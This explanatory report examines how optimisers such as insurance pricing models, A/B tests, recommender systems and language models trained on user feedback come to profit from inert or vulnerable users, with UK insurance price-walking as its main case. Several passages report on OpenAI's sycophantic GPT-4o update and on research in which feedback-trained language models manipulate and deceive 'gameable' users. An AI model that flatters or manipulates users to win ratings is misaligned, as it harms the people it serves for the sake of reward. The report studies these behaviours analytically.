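# Detecting optimisers that learn to profit from user inertia and vulnerability

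## What it means for an optimiser to exploit passive or vulnerable users

Companies set many prices, screen layouts, video feeds and chatbot answers using processes that repeatedly adjust them to raise a score, such as profit, subscriber retention, watch time or thumbs-up ratings. In this report, an *optimiser* is any such process, and the *reward* is the score. An optimiser can end up earning the most reward from people who do not switch, cancel, stop or object. Managers sometimes intend this, but it can also happen without anyone in the company intending it, or noticing it until users complain or a regulator intervenes.

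Suppose Ana and Ben each cost a home insurer £200 a year in expected claims and expenses. The insurer's model predicts that Ana will compare prices at renewal and that Ben will let his policy roll over, so the insurer quotes Ana £220 and Ben £300. These figures are invented, but the practice was common in the UK. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, reported in *General insurance pricing practices* (2019) that most firms in its sample set prices partly on whether they expected a customer to leave. Only one firm applied the same margin to all its business. Many also used price-walking, raising a customer's price at each renewal above what an equivalent new customer would pay.

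### Inertia and vulnerability

Ben shows *inertia*, which means he stays with his current provider, price or default although a better option is available. One source of inertia is inattention, as when his contract renews itself and he never looks at the alternatives. The other is switching cost, which is the money, time or effort it takes to leave. Someone may know about a better deal and decide that it isn't worth an afternoon on the phone. A reminder letter helps with inattention but doesn't reduce switching cost.

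Economists have tried to separate the effects of inattention and switching costs in American health insurance, where people can choose a new plan every year but mostly don't. In *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*, Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2021) modelled the choice of drug cover in two stages, first whether a person pays attention and then which plan they pick. They found that inattention was an important source of inertia, and that switching costs also played a role, particularly for people less able or willing to choose carefully.

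Some people stay put because they are content. *Sources of inertia in the individual health insurance market* (Drake, Ryan and Dowd, 2022) accounts for this in data from California's insurance marketplace by including a preference for keeping the same provider in its model. It estimates that removing inattention and hassle would cut repeat choices of the same plan by 53 percentage points, and that together they cost each household about $1,790 in 2018, half the median household's annual premium. These estimates come from a fitted model of choice rather than an experiment that made people attentive, so they depend on the model's assumptions, but the error would have to be large for contentment alone to explain the gap.

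*Vulnerability* is a condition that makes a person easier to harm in a given dealing. The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) lists four drivers: poor health, life events such as new caring duties, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and low capability, such as poor literacy or numeracy. The FCA treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk, not a fixed class of people. In October 2020, during the pandemic, 53% of UK adults had at least one of these characteristics, though the FCA states that not all of them will be harmed.

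Vulnerability and inertia overlap only partly. In the FCA's insurance survey, 12% of home insurance customers renewed automatically without doing any research. The figure was 25% among those who lacked confidence in managing money, so most of that group did not renew this way. A busy surgeon who ignores renewal letters is inert but probably not vulnerable in this transaction, while someone in debt who looks for a cheaper policy every year is vulnerable but not inert. The FCA's pricing data also showed no consistent link between vulnerability and higher margins. In home insurance, some of its statistical models showed slightly higher margins for vulnerable customers and others did not, and in motor insurance it found no such pattern. An optimiser that targets inertia will therefore affect some vulnerable people, miss others, and affect many people who are neither poor nor ill.

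### Four kinds of optimiser

Ben's insurer used a *demand model feeding a price optimiser*. The demand model uses data on past customers to estimate the probability that a person with given characteristics will buy or renew at each possible price. The optimiser multiplies that probability by the price to get expected revenue (or by the margin to get expected profit) and picks the price that gives the largest result. *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation* (Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich, 2026) describes this routine as widely used and warns that errors in the demand model carry through to the chosen prices. Usually once a year, at renewal, the insurer adjusts the premium and measures who stays and how much they bring in. Between renewals, British firms also tested small price changes continuously to keep their models up to date.

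Insurers have a clear commercial incentive to use such models. In *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets*, Verschuren (2021) applied them to renewals at a large Dutch car insurer, taking into account the prices offered by six competitors. Verschuren calculated that the insurer could have made substantially more profit while losing fewer customers.

*A/B testing* needs no model of the user. A company shows randomly chosen groups different versions of a screen, message or price, compares a metric across the groups, and keeps the version that does better. *Beyond Winning*, Spotify's account of its testing programme, reports 520 experiments in one year on the music service's mobile home screen alone, or ten a week. A change counts as a win if at least one success metric improves significantly and no metric gets worse. About 12% of experiments meet this standard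 in the two divisions that run most of the tests. Nothing in the account points to exploitation, but a rule of this kind can only block harms that some metric records.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more, without a person proposing each variant. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes how engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, applied this to a feed. Their system chooses a new list of videos at every request and receives a higher reward the sooner the user comes back. The videos a person sees can therefore change many times in one sitting, but the reward arrives only after many requests.

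Pricing can be described in the same way. Günther and colleagues write it as a policy π that maps a customer's features X to a price A, which yields a reward R; the insurer looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, V(π) = E[R]. Once the insurer has records from a period of randomised prices, it can use them to evaluate an effectively unlimited number of pricing rules without quoting anyone a new price. It can therefore search extensively for a profitable rule before the result affects any customer. Günther and colleagues tested their methods on a synthetic travel insurance market, so this describes what an insurer could do.

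The last kind is a *language model trained on user feedback*. The developer adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the ones users rated highly become more likely. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside several other signals. OpenAI had shipped five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it ran an A/B test on a small share of users before a launch. Two optimisers can therefore act in sequence, with reinforcement learning shaping the model and an A/B test then helping to decide whether the public gets it.

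### Who, or what, chose the exploitation

Exploitation can arise because managers chose it, because repeated experiments selected for it, or because a model learned it without anyone asking for it. The origin matters for assigning blame and determines where an investigator should look.

If managers chose to exploit passive customers, the evidence should be in strategy papers, committee minutes and the model's list of input variables. The FCA learned that a few insurers used a customer's auto-renewal setting to predict willingness to pay, and that at least one charged auto-renewing customers higher margins as a result. It is hard to see how a pricing team could do that without understanding why it worked.

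Experiments can select a harmful design that nobody set out to build. A team might test six cancellation screens and keep the one with the best retention. That screen may keep subscribers because it reminds them of something they value, or because they cannot find the button. The retention figure looks the same either way. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs the experiment log, with the variants, metric and decision rule, and data on whether the extra retained subscribers kept using the product or asked for refunds. Outsiders rarely get such logs. Luguri and Strahilevitz, in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, write that manipulative interface designs are "presumably proliferating" because firms' secret A/B tests showed them to be profitable. The "presumably" is warranted because they infer the selection from its results.

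The best evidence that a model learned exploitation unprompted is a comparison of its behaviour before and after training, on the same inputs, with no instruction to cause harm and no explicit reward for it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran that comparison in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a safety-trained model that behaved almost entirely well and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The resulting model treated most users properly but harmed the "gameable" ones, whose good ratings could be won with harmful answers. Because the experimenters controlled everything that went into training, the origin of this behaviour is about as clear as it could be. However, another language model simulated the users, so the experiment cannot show how often this happens to real people.

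A before-and-after comparison still leaves the cause of the behaviour uncertain. Language models learn from human text, which contains plenty of manipulation, so a model may manipulate by imitation and not because manipulation raises its reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes having an incentive, which means that a behaviour would raise the reward in training, from reliably acting on it. A system may not learn to act on an incentive if it has too little data or training. The paper suggests checking whether the system adapts when its influence on people changes. A developer could do this by retraining the model with a different group of users made gameable. If the harmful treatment moves to the new group, the reward is causing it.

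Real cases combine people's choices with what an optimiser learns from data. A few British insurers reviewed their pricing variables and dropped some that, according to the FCA, "unintentionally correlated with potential vulnerability". Managers at those firms had chosen to optimise prices, but the link to vulnerability came from the data. At OpenAI, people chose to add a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training produced a model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company released the model partly because of a favourable A/B test, although expert testers had said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI believes that the ratings signal was one of several changes that together caused the problem.

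### A working test

An optimiser exploits a user when it gets more reward because the user fails to act in their own interest. Let R(a, u) be the reward from giving treatment a to user u, and let u\* be the same user when attentive and free to act. Exploitation requires R(a, u) to be greater than R(a, u\*), and the user's failure to act must cause the gap. Ben's £300 quote earns the insurer £100. If Ben were attentive, he would leave for a £220 policy elsewhere and the quote would earn nothing, so the gap is £100. Ana is already attentive, and her gap is zero. The test doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so it covers all three origins.

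To "act freely" should mean to switch with the ordinary effort involved, but without obstacles that the seller added or burdens that come from vulnerability. If it meant switching with no effort at all, every business with loyal customers would count as an exploiter. Consider a satisfied customer who knowingly pays £20 more than the cheapest rival charges because the insurer once dealt well with a burst pipe. The FCA's survey put the average effort of searching and switching at £38 a year for home insurance, so staying may be entirely rational, yet even this customer might leave if switching took no effort. Most insurers in the regulator's sample took bookings online but in most cases wanted a phone call to cancel auto-renewal. A customer whose illness makes that call an ordeal faces both an obstacle that the seller added and a burden that comes from vulnerability.

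A pricing model estimates how likely a customer is to renew, but not why. The regulator tried to work out the reasons, with mixed results. It found no link between a customer's estimated switching costs and the margin they paid, though it conceded that such costs are hard to estimate. Home insurance customers who seemed unaware of how pricing worked paid margins 6 percentage points higher than the rest; in motor insurance the difference was 1 point. But home customers who knew they could get a better deal and thought it not worth the hassle also had a median margin 14 points above that of customers who believed they had one of the cheapest deals. The same pricing rules very probably exploited some customers and charged others for a convenience they had knowingly accepted.

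The difference between informed loyalty and inertia also matters for competition. A rival can win over an informed customer with a good enough offer, so pricing based on informed loyalty can increase competition. But a better offer won't attract customers who never look at alternatives.

New-customer discounts are harder to judge. A discount by itself passes the test, since it rewards attentive customers. A seller may also accept a loss in the first year because it expects people to try the service and like it. The discount fails if it is profitable only because some customers don't notice the later price increases, so that the seller would lose money if everyone noticed. Defenders can answer that inattentive customers also received the discount, and that the seller's margins should be added up over the whole relationship. The FCA accepted this in principle. It said it would worry less if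 insurers competed for unaware customers with much lower opening prices, but it found little evidence that they did. Frequent switchers, meanwhile, collected one discount after another. On that evidence, a good part of the money went from customers who stayed to customers who switched.

The test is harder to apply to feeds and chatbots, because there is no rival quote of £220 to show what was in the user's interest. A chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up is actively giving feedback, and the failure lies in approving an answer whose faults they cannot see or do not want to see. A viewer who scrolls until midnight may be enjoying it. Carroll and colleagues face the same difficulty in defining harm. If the baseline is the person's state before they used the system, every change of taste counts as damage, although people change anyway and often for the better. One substitute is what users say they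 want, for instance whether the viewer had meant to stop at eleven, though this is a noisier measure than a rival's price.

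## How maximising a reward leads to exploiting passivity

At renewal, an insurer picks a price p for a customer with features x, such as age, claims history and *tenure*, the number of years the customer has been with the company. Let c be the expected cost of covering that customer for a year, and r(p, x) the chance that they renew at price p. The insurer's expected profit is

(p − c) × r(p, x).

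Adding a pound to the price earns an extra pound from everyone who still renews and loses the whole margin, p − c, on everyone it drives away. Profit peaks where the gain and the loss cancel out:

p − c = r / s,

where s is the fall in the renewal chance for each extra pound. Take a group in which 80% renew at the best price. If one more pound would drive away two customers in every hundred, the best margin is 0.80 / 0.02 = £40. If it would drive away only one in every two hundred, the best margin is £160. The less customers respond to price, the more it pays to charge them. For customers who don't respond at all there is no best price, and the quote keeps rising until a legal cap or a complaint stops it.

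### A worked example

In this invented example, every customer costs £200 to cover and the insurer can quote either £220 or £280.

| Customers | Renew at £220 | Expected profit at £220 | Renew at £280 | Expected profit at £280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 90% | £18 | 20% | £16 |
| Inert | 95% | £19 | 90% | £72 |
| Everyone, if 28% are inert | 91.4% | £18.28 | 39.6% | £31.68 |

An insurer that can tell active customers from inert ones quotes £220 to the active customers and £280 to the inert ones, and earns an average of £33.12 per customer. It can do this using only the renewal rates, without any concept of vulnerability.

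Removing the feature that separates the groups doesn't help customers here. The insurer then has to quote everyone the same price, and £280 earns far more than £220. Inert customers pay what they paid before, active customers get a quote £60 higher, and the insurer earns only £1.44 less per customer. Removing the feature would lower the price for inert customers only if they made up less than about 4% of all customers.

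A rule against price changes that hurt retention can also push the insurer towards targeting. At a uniform £280, 60% of customers leave, so the rule would probably block the increase. With separate prices, 90% stay, barely fewer than if everyone paid £220, so the rule could easily allow the targeted increase.

### How each kind of optimiser gets there

A demand model feeding a price optimiser solves the problem directly, but it can estimate r reliably only where similar customers have received different prices. Randomised price tests supply that variation, and with them the insurer can skip the demand model altogether. Günther and colleagues start from a standard formula for scoring a pricing rule π on n past customers:

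estimated value of π = (1/n) × Σ Rᵢ × 1[Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)] / qᵢ.

Here Rᵢ is the profit from customer i, Aᵢ is the price they were offered, and qᵢ is the probability that the experiment offered them that price. The middle term is 1 if the rule would have quoted the same price and 0 otherwise. Suppose the insurer tossed a coin to decide whether to offer each customer £220 or £280, and now wants to score the rule "£280 if auto-renewal is on, £220 if it is off". It keeps only the customers who got the price the rule prescribes, and counts each of them twice to make up for the half or so of the sample that it drops. If the auto-renewal setting identified inert customers perfectly, the estimate would be around £33 per customer.

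The method depends on exploration, which means trying prices that may turn out badly in order to learn from them. An insurer that never tested prices above £230 has no data on how customers respond to £280. Günther and colleagues partly address this by assuming that expected profit varies smoothly with price, which lets them extend estimates to untested prices. Their simulated experiment was cautious, varying the insurer's profit loading by up to 20% in either direction, which changed the premium by only about 1%.

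An A/B test that ignores customer features compares the average results of the two prices and shows that £280 does better. This doesn't take much data, since with 200 customers in each group, the £13.40 gap in the example would be nearly five times its standard error. If the company then breaks the result down by auto-renewal setting, it also finds the targeted rule.

Bandit algorithms run this kind of test continuously, shifting customers towards the prices that have earned most while still trying the others now and then. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) traces their use in pricing theory back to 1974. It distinguishes them from reinforcement learning algorithms that also consider the state of the system, which at renewal might include a customer's tenure and last price rise. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Insurance Portfolio Pursuit* (2024) makes a similar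 distinction between an earlier study of new quotes, which treated each customer as a separate decision, and one of renewals, which considered the whole customer portfolio, so that each decision affected later ones. The renewals study, *Reinforcement learning for pricing strategy optimization in the insurance industry* (2019), trained a system to balance keeping customers against raising revenue.

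When a language model is trained on user feedback, the answer takes the place of the price, and r becomes the chance of a thumbs-up. The model explores by giving different answers to similar questions. If some users reward a harmful answer and the model gives it often enough for training to pick up the pattern, the reward favours giving it to those users, just as it favours charging inert customers £280.

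### Time horizon

The figures above count one year's profit. An insurer that plans further ahead has more reason to offer active customers the lower price, but it still earns more from inert customers at the higher one. If each customer's price and yearly renewal chance stay fixed, an active customer brings in £48.78 over three years at £220 and only £19.84 at £280, because so few stay at the higher price. An inert customer brings in £54.20 at £220 and £195.12 at £280. If the insurer must quote one price to everyone, £280 remains the more profitable choice until it looks thirty years ahead, even if it values distant profits as highly as this year's.

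High prices also change the mix of customers. After one year at a uniform £280, 20% of the active customers and 90% of the inert ones remain. Without new arrivals, the inert share rises from 28% to 64%. A demand model refitted to the remaining customers would estimate much lower price sensitivity and imply a higher margin, although no individual had changed.

### Letting sleeping dogs lie

So far r has depended only on the price. But a renewal notice can also prompt a customer to shop around, and Verschuren found signs of this among Dutch car insurance customers. The data cover 71,522 renewal offers to 30,738 customers between 2017 and 2019, with price changes from a 9% cut to a 27% rise. Customers left after about 29% of the offers.

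The insurer set these prices according to risk, and high-risk customers may leave more or less often for reasons unrelated to the price change. Verschuren dealt with this using propensity scores, which estimate how likely a customer with given characteristics was to receive a particular price change. If two customers were equally likely to get a 10% increase and only one did, comparing them comes close to an experiment. One version of the analysis sorted the price changes into five bands and used each customer's ten closest matches to estimate what that customer would have done in the other bands. Another treated the price change as a continuous quantity. Both versions assume that nothing outside the recorded data influenced both the price and the decision to leave. Nobody can test that assumption, though Verschuren considers it likely to hold because the insurer based its prices on recorded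 risk factors.

The share of customers leaving jumped at small price changes. They seemed to react more to the fact that the price had changed than to the amount. Verschuren attributes this to the notice insurers must send about any change, which draws customers' attention to competing offers. Insurers therefore often prefer to leave prices more or less alone and "let sleeping dogs lie". The study didn't measure attention, so this explanation rests on how the share of customers leaving varied with the price change. The effect may not be universal, since an earlier study by Guelman and Guillén, whose method Verschuren extended, found no such jump in a portfolio where only 6% of policies lapsed.

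If the effect is real, an optimiser has reason to avoid small increases. It can leave a passive customer's price alone or, if it is going to alert the customer anyway, raise the price enough to justify the risk. In Verschuren's calculations, the price changes that maximised expected profit were mostly large. When the calculation covered three years, the increases were slightly smaller at first and larger later, because an early increase makes the policy less competitive in the following years. The offers with the highest expected profit tended to target customers who were less sensitive to price and not too costly to insure.

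The amount of money at stake is much less certain. The continuous version of the analysis predicted up to 102% more profit, with under 20% of customers leaving. The banded version predicted at most 20% more profit, with no increase in departures. Neither figure comes from customers who received the proposed prices. The continuous version was also less successful at making the compared groups similar, so its larger figure is more doubtful.

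### Learning prices on comparison sites

Reinforcement learning for insurance has also moved closer to commercial practice, though for a different kind of sale. In *Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via Reinforcement Learning*, Treetanthiploet, Zhang and colleagues (2023), two of whom worked at the insurer esure, trained a system to quote for new customers on British comparison sites. Experimenting with live quotes would have been expensive and risky, so they trained the system offline on simulated customers. The customers' decisions came from a model, fitted beforehand, of how likely a customer is to accept a quote given competitors' prices. On synthetic data based on real motor insurance quotes, the system earned more than every alternative they tried except one with perfect information about the market.

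Everyone in the simulation is comparing prices, and the reward is the expected profit in the first year, which excludes renewals, so the results are not evidence that reinforcement learning exploits inertia. Treetanthiploet and colleagues chose that reward because longer forecasts are less certain, but they mention that insurers routinely estimate a customer's value over several time horizons. Using a five-year figure instead would be a small change to the code, and it would reward the system for winning customers whom the insurer expects to stay and pay more. A system that prices renewals would also learn more easily because it would have many more successes to learn from. Only about 2% of the quotes in their data led to a sale, while renewal rates are much higher.

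### Why competition may not remove the practice

A rival's better offer has no effect on customers who never look at alternatives, so more competition can lower the best price for active customers without changing what inert customers pay. The usual reply is that a rival could win inert customers by advertising that they are being overcharged.

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why a rival may not expose a firm's hidden charges. In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to provide. Guests who don't think about extras when they book end up spending $20 on things like parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the room price down to $80, so the hotel breaks even. A rival then offers rooms at $100 with free extras and tells everyone about the first hotel's charges. Guests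 who get the message realise that they can book the $80 room and avoid the extras, an inconvenience equivalent to $10. The total of $90 is still less than the rival's price, so they stay with the first hotel. The rival gains no guests by informing them, a result Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

Their model also shows when firms will keep hiding the charge. Let α be the share of customers who overlook the charge, e the cost to an aware customer of avoiding it, and m the most a firm can charge. A firm that reveals the charge can collect e from everyone, because aware customers avoid anything higher. A firm that hides the charge collects m, but only from unaware customers. Hiding is more profitable if α × m > e, or α > e/m. In the hotel example, this means more than half the guests must be unaware. If fewer are, competing firms reveal the charge and cut it to e. Making the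 charge easier for aware customers to avoid can therefore make hiding it more attractive, because it reduces what a firm can earn by revealing the charge.

Renewal pricing fits this model fairly well if we treat the first-year discount as the cheap room and later increases as the extras. An insurer that promised never to raise its prices would have to charge more in the first year. Customers who understood its advertising might then do better by taking another insurer's first-year discount and switching every year.

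Competition works better when customers learn quickly. In an extended version of the model, unaware customers pay the hidden charge several times before they catch on. With the hotel's numbers and five purchases per customer, the share of unaware guests needed to meet the condition is 62.5% if they take four purchases to learn. If they learn after two, no share is large enough. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer add-on fees the longer they have held an account, the opposite of price-walking. One likely reason is that a bank fee appears as a separate item on a statement, while a renewal price looks wrong only next to a competitor's quote.

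In that model, aware and unaware customers face the same prices. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) considers what happens when firms can tell them apart. In its banking example, everyone expects to overdraw by the same amount, but naive customers overdraw by $2 more than they expect. If a quarter of customers are naive and the bank can't tell which, its most profitable overdraft fee is 50 cents per dollar. If it can tell, it charges naive customers $2 per dollar and everyone else nothing. Perfect competition leaves these fees unchanged, because customers choose a bank without anticipating the extra charges. Banks instead compete by paying customers to open an account, which hands back the overdraft profits. Banks therefore earn nothing extra when they can identify naive customers, but those customers end up about $1.13 worse off. The others lose about 13 cents, because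 they no longer share in the profits made from naive customers.

The result changes if heavy users overdraw because they value the convenience and know what it will cost. A bank with a high overdraft fee would then lose them to a cheaper competitor, and under perfect competition the fee would fall to cost whether or not banks could identify heavy users. In this model, competition brings the fee down to cost only if customers take it into account when choosing a bank.

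Targeting doesn't always reduce total welfare, which is the best argument for it. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe phone plans with high charges for extra minutes, where alert customers give up useful calls to avoid the charges and naive customers don't. If the company can identify both groups perfectly, it drops the charge for alert customers, who no longer need to ration their calls, and total welfare is as high as it can be. Renewal pricing looks similar, since active customers are the ones who spend time shopping around, and in the worked example targeting spares most of them from having to leave. The objection is then about who pays. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that discrimination by naivety never makes some people better off without making others worse off. They acknowledged in 2017 that direct evidence of firms discriminating this way was limited. The FCA's later evidence on auto-renewal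 settings is close to direct evidence, although such a setting doesn't separate naive customers from contented ones.

The current insurer knows more about a customer's inertia than competing firms do. Johnen (2015) finds that private knowledge about which customers are naive softens competition, and that disclosing it to all firms would leave consumers better off. Firms may also compete less if their algorithms are similar. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models companies whose predictions are correlated, for instance because they train on similar data, and finds that consumers do worse as the correlation rises.

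### Reading the incentive from a causal diagram

The reasoning so far started from known or assumed renewal rates, but a company or regulator can look for the incentive before any data exist by drawing a *causal influence diagram*. The diagram has nodes for the decision, the reward and each other relevant variable, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a variable into the decision means that the optimiser has access to that variable when it decides.

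Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define two properties that one can look for in such a diagram:

- A variable X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some change to X would change the decision. To check whether this is possible, first delete the arrows into the decision from inputs that add no useful information about the reward. A response incentive is possible if and only if a path of arrows still leads from X to the decision.
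- A variable X has an *instrumental control incentive* if influencing it is a means to reward. Formally, let X take the value it would have under some decision d while everything else stays as it was. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, this changes the expected reward. It is possible if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward.

For renewal pricing, the decision is the price and the reward is profit. Vulnerability sometimes causes inertia, which makes a customer more likely to leave auto-renewal on, to have a long tenure and to overlook the renewal notice. The optimiser sets the price using the auto-renewal setting, the tenure and the expected cost of claims, so arrows run from these three to the price. The price affects the customer's attention, and both affect whether the customer renews. Arrows also run from the price, the cost and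 the renewal decision to profit.

One path in this diagram is vulnerability → inertia → auto-renewal setting → price. The setting helps to predict renewal, so its arrow to price remains after the deletion step, and a response incentive is possible for both inertia and vulnerability. The optimal price can therefore depend on vulnerability although nobody records it. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example in which a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. If race affects which school applicants attend, and the school affects their grades, the predictor has an incentive to respond to race even though race is not an input. It has no incentive to respond to gender, which does not affect grades in the example. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive to respond to race.

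Another path is price → attention → renewal → profit, which makes an instrumental control incentive on attention possible. The optimiser may gain by choosing prices that customers don't notice, and the sleeping-dogs effect is evidence that price affects attention in at least one market. In other businesses, the decision might be whether to send subscribers a reminder, or which videos to show a viewer when those videos may change the viewer's tastes. Renewal itself also meets the criterion, as it would in any business that wants to keep its customers, so someone still has to judge which of the possible incentives are objectionable.

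For recommender systems, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on a separate model's prediction of what the user would have clicked on without being influenced, instead of on actual clicks. A pricing version might score every quote using the renewal rates of active customers. In the worked example, that would set everyone's price at £220 and cut the insurer's profit from £33.12 a head to £18.28, so few insurers are likely to adopt it voluntarily.

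The method can miss proxies that are left out of the diagram. An insurer might remove the auto-renewal setting and tenure from its inputs and find no remaining path from inertia to price, even though payment method or email provider still carries the same information. More generally, the conclusions depend on the arrows being correct. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the causal relationships must be known, and that the diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. An ordinary diagram also has only one decision-maker, but *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to several, with insurance pricing as a case study.

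Even a correct diagram doesn't show how large an incentive is. Targeting earns the insurer £14.84 more per customer than charging everyone £220, but only £1.44 more than charging everyone £280, and the diagram is the same in both comparisons. It may also fail to show exploitation that involves no targeting. If the optimiser receives no customer features, the diagram has no path from inertia to price and hence no response incentive, yet charging everyone £280 is profitable only because so many customers are inert.

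Finally, a weak learner may never act on an incentive that the diagram correctly identifies, but an improved version may. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that can raise their performance by changing which users they face or what those users want. They found that adding meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm adjusts how the system learns, could make systems start acting on this incentive. In their simplified model of content recommendation, strong meta-learners improved their results this way. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, also sometimes failed their tests for the behaviour. Both methods passed once they added a countermeasure.

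In pricing, the equivalent would be driving active customers away because the remaining ones are more profitable. A system that maximises this year's profit may do this by accident, as in the worked example, but it gets no reward for the change in customer mix itself. A system that maximises profit over several years might be rewarded for that change. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) points out that different training methods can lead to different diagrams. A company that changes its learning algorithm or extends its time horizon therefore needs to redraw the diagram.

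## Price-walking in UK home and motor insurance

British home and motor insurance is probably the best-documented case of companies using an optimiser to profit from inertia, because the regulator could demand the insurers' own pricing records. Insurers wrote more than 45 million of these policies in 2018. The records show that firms chose to base prices on how likely each customer was to renew, though senior managers often seem to have known little about which customers paid the most.

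### How insurers built a price

Most insurers in the FCA's 2019 study set prices by adding up the claims they expected from a customer, their costs of selling and running the policy, and a margin. They estimated claims from facts about risk, such as a driver's age. They set the margin using demand models of the kind described earlier, one for first quotes and another for renewals, and could raise it where the models predicted that few customers would leave. The pricing models used between under 50 and over 400 pieces of information. These could include where a home insurance customer shopped, which web browser they used and the time of day they bought the policy.

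Expected renewals also affected the first-year price. The FCA's *Pricing practices in the retail general insurance sector* (2018), a review of 18 home insurance firms, reported that insurers often priced new policies as much as 30% below the cost of providing them. Firms generally aimed to break even after two or three years by raising prices sharply.

An insurer that discounts the first year relies on a forecast of how many customers will stay and pay more. Suppose a policy costs the insurer £200 a year to provide, and it sells the first year for £140, a loss of £60. If 80% of customers renew each time, it can charge £240 in the second year and £250 in the third, and expect to earn 0.8 × £40 + 0.64 × £50 = £64 above cost from the renewals. If only half renewed, the same prices would earn £32.50, and the discount would lose money.

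Firms chose to price this way. They told the FCA that they set prices according to how likely a customer was to renew and how profitable that customer would be over time. They had alternatives, since one firm used a uniform margin and a few others charged the same margin to everyone in a given customer group, such as those who came through a particular partner.

Senior managers may not have understood the results. Three of the 18 firms in the FCA's 2018 review had no documented pricing strategy and worked from their business plans alone. In many cases, the board and executive committee were too distant from pricing decisions. All 18 firms had a strategy for vulnerable customers, but used it mainly in call centres and not when setting prices. By 2019, most firms limited renewal prices in some way, and a majority had added protections for potentially vulnerable customers, such as switching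 off price optimisation for customers above a certain age.

Insurers didn't always need predictions about individual customers to price-walk. They often had little information about customers on products they no longer sold, so they might apply the same increase to all these customers every year.

### How the practice came to light

The FCA first raised concerns about insurers' pricing in three papers in 2016. It then required insurers to show the previous year's price on renewal notices. For the 2018 review, its staff held more than 100 meetings at the 18 firms and asked them to split the premiums of different customer groups into claims, expenses and margin. The average margin was negative for new customers and rose with the number of renewals.

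Outside pressure also grew in September 2018, when the charity Citizens Advice made a super-complaint to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) about the higher prices that loyal customers paid in five markets, including home insurance. A super-complaint is a formal complaint that certain consumer bodies can make about a whole market. The FCA published its review the following month and opened a full market study. In December the CMA recommended that the FCA look for ways to tackle price-walking. The FCA published its interim findings in October 2019 and its final report in September 2020. The resulting ban took effect on 1 January 2022, more than five years after the first papers.

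About 90% of customers in the FCA's survey believed that insurers charged new customers less than comparable existing ones, but they couldn't easily see how much extra they were paying. In the renewal letters that the FCA reviewed, some insurers attributed a price increase to higher costs or taxes, but none mentioned the end of an introductory offer.

### What the 2019 study found

For the market study, the FCA collected nearly 17 million records covering about 6 million policies between 2014 and 2018. The insurers in the sample accounted for 91% of the home market and 76% of the motor market. The FCA also surveyed more than 10,000 customers online and about 1,200 by phone. It matched some of the answers to the prices those customers had paid, so it could compare their knowledge of the market with their premiums.

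The study measured the margin as the premium minus expected claims, divided by the premium. A £300 policy with expected claims of £180 has a margin of 40%. The insurer also has to cover its expenses from this margin, so not all of it is profit. On average, margins were 17 percentage points higher for renewing customers than for new ones in combined buildings and contents insurance, and 11 points higher in motor insurance. After controlling for other characteristics, the FCA estimated that margins for customers who had stayed more than ten years were 32 points higher than for new customers in home insurance and 25 points higher in motor.

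Price-walking only partly explains why margins rose with tenure. Insurers raised their margin on the same customer from year to year, mostly over the first five renewals. But high-margin customers were slightly more likely to renew, so they made up a growing share of those who stayed. Insurers could also identify likely renewers and charge them more.

In 2018, about 4 million home and 2 million motor policyholders paid high prices, which the FCA defined as at least 50% above the market average for a customer's risk. Had they paid the average for their risk, they would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each. A ban on price-walking might not save customers this much, because insurers that lost this income would probably raise other prices.

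Long tenure alone did not explain the high prices, since about a quarter of the home customers who paid them, and nearly half of the motor customers, had been with their insurer for less than four years. Firms also charged different margins to customers with the same tenure, depending on what they expected each to accept. A ban on price-walking would do little to stop that practice.

One in three of the surveyed customers who paid high prices showed at least one sign of vulnerability, such as low financial resilience. This figure alone is weak evidence of targeting, because such signs are also common among people who don't overpay, and the study found no consistent link between vulnerability and margins. Older customers paid high prices more often, but mostly because they had been with their insurer longer.

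The evidence on income is mixed. People with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins on combined home insurance than people with higher incomes. But the FCA's 2018 review listed unemployed renters and people with low credit scores among those likely to benefit from the system, because they tended to shop around. That evidence is thinner, since the firms that supplied data on low credit scores made up only about 12% of the market. Still, it suggests the system helped some people on low incomes while overcharging others.

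### The insurers' case

Insurers mainly defended higher renewal prices as a way to recover losses on introductory discounts. This explains the first few increases, but many firms kept raising margins after they had recovered those losses. The FCA also found little evidence that customers who were unaware of the practice had received better opening prices.

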